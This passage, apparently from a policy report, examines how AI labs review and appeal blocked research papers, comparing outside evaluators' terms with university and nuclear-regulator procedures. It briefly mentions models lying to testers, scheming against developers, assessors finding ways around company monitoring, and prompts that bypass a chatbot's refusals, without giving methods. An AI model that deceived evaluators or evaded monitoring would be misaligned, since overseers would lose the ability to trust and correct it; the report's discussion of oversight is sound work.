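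METR had tested a similar arrangement earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies saw a draft a week ahead, for notice rather than approval. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text. A company could drop out without METR announcing it, which probably made the companies more willing to join but also meant that outsiders might not learn if one left because it disliked its results.

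### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. One of the principles OpenAI had published in September was that it should have time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is partly a safety measure. If an assessor discovers a way around OpenAI's monitoring, waiting a few weeks to publish could keep other people from using it.

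Among outside evaluators, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most useful account of its terms with an AI company. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December studying how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

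Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, a restriction that works like a veto. If the internal model lied to its testers far more often than the released ones, the public report couldn't include that result, even with the technical details removed.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it must first raise the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the committee, and finally to the committee directly if that doesn't resolve the dispute. The published terms don't say that the committee must decide, or by when, so this is closer to escalation than to an appeal.

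Even so, visitors there for six weeks have a clearer path to the board than longtime OpenAI researchers, because the company's public policy gives staff no direct route to that committee.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This formally rules out a purely reputational objection, but an executive who dislikes a finding could still call the evidence confidential. Apollo's protection is that it can explain how the removal weakened the report.

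Apollo Research calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and says it is essential to the agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that the company skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and the possibility of a reported refusal gives the company a reason to answer.

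Critics think the assessors' access is too limited for this to matter much. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

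Von Arx has a good point, because assessors can't publish what they never find out. But an approved list does help the people on it by at least settling whom an employee may talk to. The researchers OpenAI fired that autumn had disagreed with the company about what they could say to outsiders.

The assessors' roles also differ. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings during the work. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The terms of each assessor's engagement are a better guide to its independence than the programme's name.

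### How the terms compare

| | University research with a company sponsor | US civilian agencies | Outside evaluators of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company or agency veto a paper? | No, under policies like Stanford's | It can refuse official clearance; private writing with a disclaimer may still be possible | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but signs off those of new firms; Transluce can't publish on OpenAI's internal-only models |
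| Longest delay | 90 days at Stanford; 30 days plus 60 for patents in the model trial contract | No common limit | One week's notice in METR's early 2026 pilot; Transluce's published terms give no number of days |
| Reasons | The sponsor points to its own secrets or a possible patent | Depends on the agency; the NRC explains its decisions on differing opinions | Confidentiality; METR, Apollo and Transluce can say how cuts affected their conclusions |
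| Who settles a dispute? | The university's contracts office, then a court if necessary | Managers or an integrity official; at the NRC, a panel, an office director and then an appeal | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and a board committee; METR's redaction notice names nobody |

The university terms are formally the strongest because the sponsor can delay publication only for a limited time. The evaluators accepted much deeper cuts in return for being able to tell readers about the cuts. The evaluators' arrangement suits research at an AI company better because they, like the company's own staff, work with its secrets.

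### The objection that employees work for the company

A company could reply that none of this applies to its researchers. A professor has a duty to the public, and an evaluator is useful only if people believe it is independent. The company pays its employees, often several times what a university would, to advance its interests, and it owns what they produce. If a chef can't publish the restaurant's recipes, it isn't obvious why a machine-learning engineer should be able to publish a training method.

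That is mostly right when a paper is blocked for commercial reasons. Someone who takes a job improving a product can't reasonably expect to give the improvements to competitors, and a 90-day limit on keeping trade secrets would make little sense for a company whose advantage may last a year.

But professors draw a salary too. The AAUP addressed this in its 1915 founding declaration, which compared professors to federal judges. The president appoints judges but doesn't tell them how to decide cases, and the declaration argued that trustees should have no more control over a professor's conclusions than the president has over a judge's decisions. AI companies don't promise most of their staff that independence. Some come close when recruiting scientists. Google Research, for example, promises them freedom in choosing their work. A scientist who took the job partly for that freedom has a fair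 complaint if it doesn't extend to the results.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its engineers a formal way to argue that the agency is wrong, even though it pays them to carry out its mission and they can't publish whatever they like. It does this because an agency that regulates reactors needs to hear when one of its engineers has found a mistake. A company that sells medical advice from a chatbot has a similar interest in hearing from the researcher who measured the chatbot's errors.

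The objection also overstates how clearly payment separates evaluators from employees. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for the pilot. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. If Anthropic can pay a firm to examine its models and still want the public to believe the report, being on a company's payroll can't by itself rule out every right to publish.

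Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some control over what the evaluators publish because they needed credible safety reports, and a report persuades few people if the company could have quietly deleted the bad parts. The companies have less reason to give up control over an employee's paper, which they can publish or not as they choose. But if the paper is about the safety of the company's own products, readers have the same reason to wonder what the company removed.

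## What a fair appeal process needs

A lab could give its own researchers written publication terms, as some labs have given outside evaluators. Much of what belongs in such terms isn't specific to AI, and psychologists and lawyers have spent decades working out what makes a decision procedure fair.

### Where the criteria come from

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes and found that people preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, even when someone else gave the verdict. Bobocel and Gosse report in *Procedural Justice* that later researchers repeatedly confirmed this and also found that people accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when they have had a say. MacCoun (2005) adds that people care about the process even when their preferred one is slow or costly.

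Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure's fairness by six rules: it should treat everyone consistently, keep out the decision-makers' self-interest and preconceptions, use accurate information, provide a way to correct mistakes, take account of everyone affected, and fit accepted ethical standards. Leventhal was largely speculating, but later studies supported the rules. In one of them, managers listed the ability to appeal among the things that had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair.

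Most of this research measures whether people feel fairly treated, not whether the decision was right. A company could do well on a staff survey by listening sympathetically to every author, even if it never reversed a decision.

Lawyers pay more attention to catching mistakes. In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the American judge Henry Friendly drew up a model list of protections for people facing a government agency's decision. Ballotpedia lists ten, including an unbiased tribunal, notice of the grounds, a chance to argue against them, access to the opposing evidence, and written reasons. Some of the others, such as cross-examining witnesses, would be excessive for a nine-page conference paper.

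A company could decide how much procedure is enough by borrowing a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a wrong decision, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what burden the safeguard would place on the government. Companies don't have to apply this test, but it helps explain why an appeal over a blocked paper needs less procedure than a trial.

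The international standard ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), gives organisations guidance on handling reports of wrongdoing. Its principles are trust, impartiality and protection, and its four steps are receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. The standard applies directly only when a blocked paper is evidence of wrongdoing or an author reports retaliation. The last step is also useful in ordinary disputes, because a lab that never has to conclude a case can hold a paper indefinitely.

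### Notice and written reasons

Suppose somebody at the company dislikes three parts of the paper on medical advice in Spanish. Figure 3 shows that the assistant gives worse advice in Spanish than in English. A paragraph on page 6 gives the mixture of training data that narrowed the gap. Appendix B lists prompts that get past the assistant's refusal to discuss poisons.

The company should notify every author on the day it decides, and state whether it has refused the paper, put it on hold until a particular date, or approved it with changes. It should also name the manager who made the decision, but it can leave out the people who advised, since some reviewers will fear angry messages from authors.

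Written reasons should follow within two days, and tie each objection to a passage, a ground and a cure. For this paper, they might read:

*Figure 3, reputational: readers may think this describes the current assistant, which we updated in May. Add the date of the test. Page 6, commercial: the data mixture is secret until the next model ships in March. Remove the percentages or wait. Appendix B, hazard: these prompts still work. Remove them, but keep the success rates.*

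The author could deal with all of that in an afternoon. If the company had sent one general refusal citing "safety and other concerns", the valid objection to Appendix B would also have blocked Figure 3.

Company lawyers will see a danger in written reasons. If a patient sues over bad advice, a memo about an embarrassing chart is useful evidence, and reviewers who know that may write as little as possible. But the chart is already in the draft, so the memo adds less evidence than it seems to. Lawyers can also keep their advice in a separate document and send the author only the changes they require. The company should then promise not to treat the author's copy of the reasons as privileged. AIWI noted that OpenAI's whistleblowing policy makes no such promise about discussions of reports, which could weaken an employee's position in a later retaliation case.

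The company should also stick to its first set of objections. Under the NRC's (2023) revised procedure for differing professional opinions, the reviewing panel and the employee agree on a short summary of the issues at the start, and two senior officials must approve any later additions. A lab could use the same rule for reputational and commercial objections. It would need an exception for hazards noticed late, so that working instructions for a poison aren't published just because a reviewer missed them the first time.

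### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

A deadline has little effect unless there is a consequence for missing it. The simplest consequence is that the authors may then publish, as in the clinical trial contract.

A missed review deadline should clear a paper only if nobody has flagged a hazard. Otherwise, instructions for growing a pathogen could be released because a safety reviewer was on holiday. The authors can answer a few questions about possible misuse when they submit, and anyone involved in the review can raise a flag before the deadline by naming the page that worries them. If the first reviewer misses the deadline on a flagged paper, it goes to the second decision-maker. Naming a page that contains a trade secret could extend the company's deadline by five days.

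Some reviewers might flag everything to gain time. The company can discourage this by counting each reviewer's flags and asking anyone who raises many to explain.

The nuclear regulator has shortened its own reviews of expert disagreements, though managers will also say that experts can't work to such short deadlines. Its goal for deciding a differing professional opinion used to be 135 business days (more than six months), which it didn't always meet. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the goal is now 11 to 21 business days. The agency has also shortened a related procedure for disagreements over draft documents, which historically took 59 business days. Two trials of the new version averaged 7.5 business days.

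Two trials is a small sample, and a fast answer can be careless, but the agency's way of saving time looks sensible. It ranks disputes by their importance to safety, checks whether it has already answered the same question, and frees the assigned staff from other work. Staff used to handle disputes on top of their normal jobs, as most reviewers at AI labs presumably do.

### The author's reply

Authors should get one chance to answer the objections and submit a revised draft. The second decision-maker should read the full answer rather than a manager's summary, because the manager may have written the objections.

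A written reply from the authors is enough for most papers. *The common law*, by the Australian Law Reform Commission, describes a fair hearing as either oral or written, provided the person has a reasonable opportunity to respond. A half-hour call is worth adding when the dispute stems from a misunderstanding, such as confusion about which version of the assistant the authors tested.

Endless appeals are a risk for the company, so each appeal should be limited to one reply and one revision unless the company raises something new. Authors also need a deadline. At the NRC, an employee has ten business days to comment on the summary of issues, after which the panel can proceed with its own understanding of the dispute.

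The NRC also tells its panels to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives, which is sensible because someone with a grudge can still be right about a technical point such as a baseline. It asks employees to leave out names and insults. Both rules would have helped in the dispute over Google's chip research.

### A second decision-maker who can say yes

The person who hears the appeal shouldn't have a stake in the findings, have taken part in the first decision, or report to anyone who did. They also need to understand the paper and have the authority to release it.

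The NRC normally uses a panel of three people. The chair is a senior official, usually from a different office, and cannot be the employee's boss or boss's boss. The other members should not have authority over the employee either, and each must have the relevant skills and enough time for the work. Exceptions to these rules need permission from the agency's top staff official.

A lab may struggle to find people who meet all those conditions. If only six employees understand a technique, four may have worked on the related product and the other two may report to that product's director. The NRC has the same difficulty and excludes people who helped form the disputed position only "to the extent possible".

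Labs can split the work of deciding an appeal between two people. A research director from an unrelated division makes the decision, and a specialist with closer ties to the work answers technical questions in writing, with a copy to the author. The specialist might still slant the answers, but the author can reply to them.

The NRC's panel can only advise the office director who makes the decision. A lab should instead let its panel's decision stand unless a named executive overrules it in a signed statement. This still leaves the final decision with the company.

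Three readers may be too many for a dispute over one sentence. The company could assign one reader to appeals over edits and three to appeals over outright refusals.

### Protection from retaliation

Few researchers will appeal if they expect it to hurt their chances of promotion. A company should forbid both general punishments, such as firing or a smaller bonus, and ones specific to research, such as taking away computing time or delaying the researcher's next paper. It should count time spent on an appeal as ordinary work, so that nobody loses a promotion over it, as one of the chip paper's critics at Google allegedly did.

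Colleagues can retaliate too. A product team might stop sharing data with someone who embarrassed it. The NRC bars reprisals by peers as well as managers. The people who hear appeals also need protection from retaliation. BSI's *International whistleblowing management system published* (2021) says the ISO standard is meant to protect "other interested parties involved" as well as whistleblowers.

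The company also has to check for retaliation at the right time. OpenAI follows up on some misconduct complaints 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but a researcher who appeals in February may not see any effect until the annual performance review in December. Someone outside the researcher's reporting line should look at that review before it becomes final.

An employee who is about to be fired for poor work could file an appeal to keep their job. The company should therefore still be able to discipline people for reasons supported by records from before the appeal. This will sometimes protect a manager who is retaliating but started a file on the employee early.

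A promise not to retaliate should also assure authors that telling colleagues about an appeal doesn't breach a non-disparagement clause. One anonymous DeepMind employee, quoted by The A.V. Club, said of the clause in their own contracts, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

### Records and yearly figures

A company should record the dates and results for each paper, as intelligence agencies must, along with who made the decision, the reasons and the reply. The NRC keeps its case files for 30 years. A lab could keep its files for less time, but should keep each one for at least as long as the paper stays blocked.

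Each year, the lab should publish how many papers it approved, changed, delayed and refused, on what grounds, how long the decisions took, and how many appeals succeeded. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published the number of dissents its staff file each year. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found no commitment in OpenAI's whistleblowing policy to measure how well the system works or report on it regularly.

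Companies can reasonably worry that reporting small numbers could reveal sensitive information. A line such as "one biology paper refused as a hazard" could help rivals and criminals guess what the research was about. To reduce this risk, the company can leave out the subject and combine figures from several years.

Managers can also make the figures look better by persuading authors to withdraw papers before they are refused, so the company should count withdrawals that follow an objection. Readers will need to wait for enough appeals before judging the process. If the first three all fail, that means very little, but forty failures without a success would suggest that the appeal is a formality.

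### Remedies short of refusal

A second decision-maker who can only approve or refuse a paper will often refuse it, since most papers have flaws. A company should offer other remedies and require anyone who refuses a paper to explain why none of them would work.

**Cutting passages** suits Appendix B, because doctors can learn how often the assistant fails without seeing the prompts. The authors should be able to tell readers that they left something out, because other scientists may otherwise fail to reproduce the result and conclude that the authors made a mistake.

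**Delay with an end date** works for an unshipped product, a pending patent or a flaw that engineers are still fixing. DeepMind's embargoes of up to six months are an example. To protect the authors' claim to have been first, the company can let them post a cryptographic hash of the paper. This short string of characters, computed from the file, reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone can later use it to check that the file existed when the hash was posted. It won't stop a rival who publishes first from getting most of the citations.

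**Releasing a paper to selected readers** gets a dangerous finding to people who can act on it, such as other labs' safety teams or a government testing institute. It is a bad remedy when the finding embarrasses the company, because the company could choose readers who would keep it quiet.

A company can easily add **a disclaimer** that the authors' views are not its own. Journalists may ignore it and report, accurately, that the company's own researchers have found a fault in its product.

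**Removing the company's name** goes further and has a worse side effect: it can hide a conflict of interest. Readers need to know when the people testing a product work for the firm that sells it or for a competitor, which is why journals commonly ask authors to declare such interests. The authors should at least be able to keep their own names on the paper and state their employer in the declaration. Since the declaration would then name the company anyway, a disclaimer would work just as well.

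A fair process lets authors who lose an appeal **say that their paper was withheld**. Outside evaluators can already tell readers when a company's cuts affected their conclusions. Similarly, an employee could write on a CV, "One paper, 2026, withheld by employer on commercial grounds", which would explain a gap to the next employer without revealing any secrets. Hardly any company would want that line to say "reputational grounds", so companies might hesitate to block papers for that reason.

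### Different rules for different grounds

The Supreme Court's test gives different results for the three objections to the medical paper.

A communications department represents the company, so it is likely to decide badly when it judges Figure 3. If the chart is accurate, the company can respond publicly, with more money and public attention than the authors have. Objections based on reputation therefore need the most independent review.

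The company is more likely to make a mistake with the data mixture on page 6 later, when the secret is out and nobody remembers to lift the block. Commercial blocks therefore need an expiry date. Some secrets stay valuable for years, so it would be unreasonable to set the same limit for every paper. Instead, whoever imposes the block can pick a date, and give fresh reasons if the company wants to renew it. A different person should approve each renewal, or it will become automatic.

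A mistaken release of Appendix B can't be undone, so whoever hears that appeal needs to know about poisons, and their independence is worth little without that knowledge.

| | Reputational ground | Commercial ground | Hazard ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the appeal | Someone with no tie to the product or communications team | A senior researcher from another division, advised by a lawyer | A specialist in the danger, who took no part in the first review |
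| If the company misses its first deadline | The authors may publish | Five more days if someone has named the secret, then the authors may publish | The paper goes to the second decision-maker |
| How long a block can last | An accurate finding shouldn't stay blocked | Until a stated date, renewable with fresh reasons | Until a stated date, when a specialist looks again |
| Usual remedy | Correction or disclaimer | Cuts or delay | Cuts or selected readers |

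Once the grounds for blocking have different rules, a manager has a reason to choose the most convenient one. Someone who wants to remove Figure 3 could call it a hazard by arguing that it shows fraudsters whom the assistant is most likely to mislead. The second decision-maker should therefore start by checking whether the stated ground applies. A passage is a hazard if it would let a stranger do harm they couldn't have done before. Figure 3 fairly clearly wouldn't, although some charts would be harder to judge.

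When a passage contains a trade secret and also poses a danger, the company should state both objections, and each should be judged separately. If the secret becomes public, the commercial objection no longer applies, and someone has to decide whether the danger alone is serious enough to withhold the paper.

### A paper due in 45 days

Suppose the authors submit the medical paper for review 45 days before a conference deadline. A workable schedule, in calendar days, looks like this:

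| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authors submit the draft and the conference date |
| 10 | The company makes its first decision |
| 12 | The authors receive written reasons |
| 17 | The authors reply, attach a revised draft and appeal |
| 27 | The second decision-maker rules |
| 37 | If the appeal fails, an outside reader gives an opinion |
| 40 | The company releases the paper or answers the opinion in writing |
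| 45 | Conference deadline |

By day 17 the authors have removed the prompts and percentages and added the date of the test. The communications department now says Figure 3 should be removed entirely, and the second decision-maker agrees. On day 37 the outside reader reports that the chart is accurate and the paper makes little sense without it. If the company agrees by day 40 to keep the figure, the authors have five days to finish.

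Now suppose the company allows 30 days for the review and 30 for the appeal, similar to the government's targets. Even if the authors appeal immediately, they get an answer on day 60, fifteen days after the deadline and too late for this conference. If the limits are in business days, as in the intelligence agencies' directive, the two stages take twelve weeks and the answer comes on day 84.

The shorter schedule is demanding. Ten calendar days contain six to eight working days, which is about what the NRC's two trials took. A paper with difficult experiments could need longer, so the second decision-maker should be able to ask the authors for an extension, which they might grant if the alternative is a rushed rejection.

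Submitting a paper 45 days before the conference deadline is also hard for authors, who often don't have final results by then. They could submit an early draft with the method and likely findings, and the reviewers would later check only what changed. If they submit two weeks before the deadline, as Google required in 2020, they will get the reasons for a block on day 12 and have two days to respond. If a late paper contains no secret or hazardous information, the authors can submit it to the conference while the appeal continues.

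### Who could hear a last appeal from outside

Some disputes need a reviewer from outside the company, because everyone inside it ultimately works for the same chief executive. There are several candidates, but the company could win over any of them without doing anything improper.

**A retired researcher** who signs a confidentiality agreement is the quickest and cheapest option, since the reader needs no staff and can start the same week. But if the company chooses and pays the reader, someone who often sides with authors may not get a second case. Many retired researchers also own shares in a lab or have friends who run one. The Reuters report on outside evaluators describes similar worries among experts about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them. The author and the company could choose the reader together from a list that excludes anyone who owns shares in the company or its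 rivals, and the fee could be the same whatever the reader decides. Knowledge also dates quickly in this field, so someone who retired five years ago may not be much help with a new method.

AIWI already runs a service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders anonymously put questions to jointly selected independent experts without revealing confidential information. An author could use it to find out whether an objection makes sense in general, but the expert can't rule on a paper without reading it.

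**A standing panel shared by several labs** would see enough cases to become consistent, while a single lab might not have many. Staff at the nuclear regulator make thousands of decisions a year and formally dispute about ten or fewer, according to Nuclear News. But the panel's members would depend on fees from all the labs, which share an interest in avoiding findings that make AI products look bad. A lab that lost too often could also leave. The panel's founders could make leaving harder by charging labs a yearly fee instead of a fee per case, and by requiring a year's public notice before a lab withdraws.

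Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle to a shared panel. Labs have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, and the panel would read unpublished work from every participating lab. Competing labs that jointly decide which research is published may also need advice on competition law.

**A board committee** can see the company's secrets and has power over executives. OpenAI will give its foundation's safety committee the full findings of one outside evaluator. But directors have a duty to the company, usually get their information from its managers, and may owe their seats to the chief executive. They also rarely have time to read a technical appendix. A committee would judge an appeal better if it heard the author without executives in the room and hired its own specialist.

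A company could start by using retired researchers as outside readers, and set up a panel with other labs if enough cases arise. It could agree to follow the outside reader's decision on reputational objections and treat it as advice on all others. Companies often sign binding arbitration agreements, so they could plausibly accept a binding decision on whether to publish an embarrassing chart. The other objections are different because few companies would let an outsider decide whether to publish a training method, and an outside reader who misjudged a hazard wouldn't be held responsible for the consequences.

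### Whether a company may publish what it likes

Some would say that a lab that owns its employees' papers is being generous when it releases any of them, and shouldn't have to justify blocking others.

An appeal doesn't take away the company's right to block a paper. But the person using that right may be a communications manager with many drafts to read and a product launch that week, and the chief executive might have been happy to release the paper. An appeal lets the company's leaders check whether they agree with the reviewer's decision.

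A lab's right to withhold research also doesn't entitle it to mislead readers. Suppose a lab finishes ten studies of its assistant's effects, and five are favourable. If it publishes those five and one of the others, readers see favourable results in 83 percent of the studies, when the true figure is half, even if every published paper is accurate. A company that publishes nothing about its own products doesn't create this problem, and it has a much stronger claim to complete discretion than a lab that cites its own research to show customers and governments that its models are safe.

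Appeals needn't take much of a lab's staff time, though the concern is fair. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must hear differing views without letting them consume disproportionate resources. If a lab reviews 500 papers a year, blocks 25, and hears 12 appeals that each take three people two days, it spends 72 working days on appeals, or about a third of one employee's year.

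A more worrying possibility is that managers respond by stopping research earlier. If refusing a finished paper requires written reasons, a panel and perhaps an outsider, it is easier to tell the researcher to study something else before the work starts. Google's sensitive-topics review already worked partly this way. A company could let researchers appeal when a manager cancels a project after the first results are in, but it can't hold a hearing about every idea that someone informally discourages, so some papers that an appeal might have rescued will never be written.

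### A checklist for judging a lab's process

A researcher with a job offer can ask the hiring manager these questions, and employees can compare the answers with the written policy. The most important question is whether the person who hears the appeal can release the paper, because without that power the company is offering only a discussion.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
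| Can I read the policy before I sign a contract? | Yes, here it is | You can see it once you start |
| Who tells me that my paper is blocked? | The manager who decided, on the same day | Your boss will probably hear something |
| What will the reasons contain? | The passage, the ground and the change that would settle it | General feedback |
| What happens if nobody replies in time? | You may publish, or a flagged paper moves to the next stage | We try to be quick |
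| Can I answer the objections? | Yes, and the second decision-maker reads your answer | You can talk to your manager |
| Who hears the appeal? | Someone with the right expertise who doesn't report to the first decision-maker | The same committee |
| Can that person release the paper? | Yes, unless a named executive overrules them in writing | They make a recommendation |
| Will I have an answer before the conference? | Yes, if you submit 45 days ahead | It depends on the paper |
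| When does a commercial block end? | On a date in the decision | When it stops being sensitive |
| What can I have instead of a refusal? | Cuts, a dated delay, selected readers or a disclaimer | We approve papers or we don't |
| Who checks that my career hasn't suffered? | Someone outside your reporting line, at your next performance review | We don't tolerate retaliation |
| How many appeals succeeded last year? | A number, with refusals and withdrawals beside it | We don't track that |
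| Can anyone outside the company look at it? | Yes, a reader we choose together | Our lawyers are very independent |

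## Appeals when a paper may be dangerous

A company has its best reason to refuse appeals when a paper could help someone do serious harm. It can still release a safe paper a year after wrongly blocking it, but nobody can take back a published method for making a virus more contagious. Every appeal is another chance for the company to release a dangerous paper by mistake, so perhaps the first refusal should be final.

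Wrongly publishing a dangerous paper is worse than wrongly blocking a safe one, because only the refusal can be reversed later. But a company usually won't reverse a refusal unless someone has to review it, and delay can also do harm. If a paper describes a flaw in software that hospitals use, the hospitals stay exposed for as long as the paper stays blocked. Whether an appeal is worth the risk depends on how many mistakes of each kind it corrects and how many it adds.

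### An example with invented numbers

No lab has published the error rates of its safety reviews, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers flag 100 papers as possible hazards, and 10 of them are dangerous. The first review blocks 9 of those 10, along with 18 of the 90 safe papers. Two-thirds of the 27 blocked papers are therefore safe, even though the reviewers judged most papers of both kinds correctly.

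An appeal panel reviews blocks on 9 safe papers and 3 dangerous ones. It reverses the block on 70 percent of the safe papers and 10 percent of the dangerous ones. On average, it releases 6.3 safe papers and 0.3 dangerous ones, or 21 safe papers for every dangerous one. The appeals do net good only if releasing a dangerous paper is less than 21 times as bad as suppressing a safe one.

That might be true of prompts that get a chatbot to write scam emails, since the company can fix the chatbot within weeks, but it is plainly false of a method that could start a pandemic.

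The result depends mostly on how often the panel releases a dangerous paper. If the panel released every safe paper instead of 70 percent of them, the break-even figure would rise only from 21 to 30. If it still released 70 percent of safe papers but wrongly released 1 percent of dangerous ones instead of 10 percent, the figure would rise to 210. A company should therefore spend its money on specialists who can recognise the danger, and give them time to test it.

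The first review in this example also released one dangerous paper, more than three times as many as the appeals added. A company that abolished appeals but didn't change its first review would address only the smaller source of dangerous releases.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of US officials, hears appeals from people who want secret documents released. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), the panel ruled on 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019. It released 32 percent in full and 43 percent in part, and kept 25 percent secret. Many were decades old, so a lab shouldn't expect to reverse three-quarters of its refusals. But partial release was the most common result, and the invented example doesn't allow it. A panel that can remove the dangerous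 page has less reason to risk releasing the whole paper.

The panel also waits 60 days before releasing anything, so that the head of the agency that lost can appeal to the president. A lab could copy this with a five-day wait, during which a named executive can stop the release in writing. But a lab should decide appeals faster than the panel, which decided 24 in the 2019 financial year and had 1,286 waiting. At that rate, the backlog would take more than 50 years to clear. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that in 400 of the pending appeals, the panel was still waiting for agencies to send the records.

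### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most think it is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the virus at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

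If any one of several people can release something, the most permissive person decides for all of them. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased, because each person's estimate of whether release would do more good than harm is a little off, and the person who errs most optimistically releases it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly favouring a harmful release, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose an author can appeal to a committee, then the chief scientist, then the board, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous paper. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. In practice they would read the same draft and might share blind spots, so the chance would probably be between 10 and 27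 percent.

Later appeals also do less good, because the first has already released most of the safe papers. In the invented example, a second and third appeal would release about 2.5 more safe papers and 0.5 more dangerous ones. They would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous paper were less than five times as bad as suppressing a safe one, which seems unlikely for a paper that poses a real hazard. So authors should get one appeal on hazard grounds. If an outside reader later disagrees with the panel, that opinion should go back to the same panel, not to someone new who can release the paper.

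The same three people do much better if they vote together. The table shows the results if each of them, judging independently, would release 70 percent of the safe papers and 10 percent of the dangerous ones.

| Who can release the paper | Safe papers freed, out of 9 | Dangerous papers freed, out of 3 | Worth it if a dangerous release is less than this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 8.8 | 0.81 | 11 |
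| A single reader | 6.3 | 0.30 | 21 |
| Two of the three | 7.1 | 0.084 | 84 |
| All three together | 3.1 | 0.003 | 1,029 |

A majority vote does better than a single reader on both counts, so it suits most hazards. For the worst ones, such as help with weapons that could kill thousands, release should require a unanimous panel, even though more than half of the safe papers would then stay blocked. The last figure in the table is too high, because specialists with similar training make similar mistakes. If one dangerous paper in a hundred would get past all three, the break-even figure drops to about 100. For the most severe hazards, even a unanimous panel may not be reliable enough to release a full method, so it should release only a cut version.

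Every panel must also apply the same written standard. Otherwise authors will wait for a lenient panel, and managers will try to pick a strict one. The panel should decide by majority whether a hazard is severe enough to require unanimity, or reviewers will call every hazard severe.

A block with an end date creates a similar problem, since each yearly review gives the paper another chance of release. Later reviewers should therefore consider only what has changed, such as whether someone else has published the method or engineers have fixed the flaw.

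The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one person can stop something, the most pessimistic person decides, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. If four departments must approve a paper and each independently objects to 10 percent of safe papers, about 34 percent of safe papers will be blocked. DeepMind's researchers reportedly need several approvals, so this example is closer to how labs work than the story about the HIV scientists. A lab that refuses appeals so that one optimist can't release a dangerous paper may already be letting one pessimist block safe ones.

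The philosophers admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. But Ellsberg exposed what a government had concealed from its citizens, which is more like publishing an embarrassing chart than a recipe for a virus. His case is a good reason not to apply the one-appeal rule to reputational blocks. A closer comparison to a dangerous paper is *The Progressive*, a magazine that worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the answer in 1979. The philosophers think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

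### Two papers on bird flu

Something close to an appeal over dangerous research took place in 2012. Two teams with US funding had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted another to *Nature*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the natural virus didn't spread easily between people but had killed more than half of the few known to have caught it.

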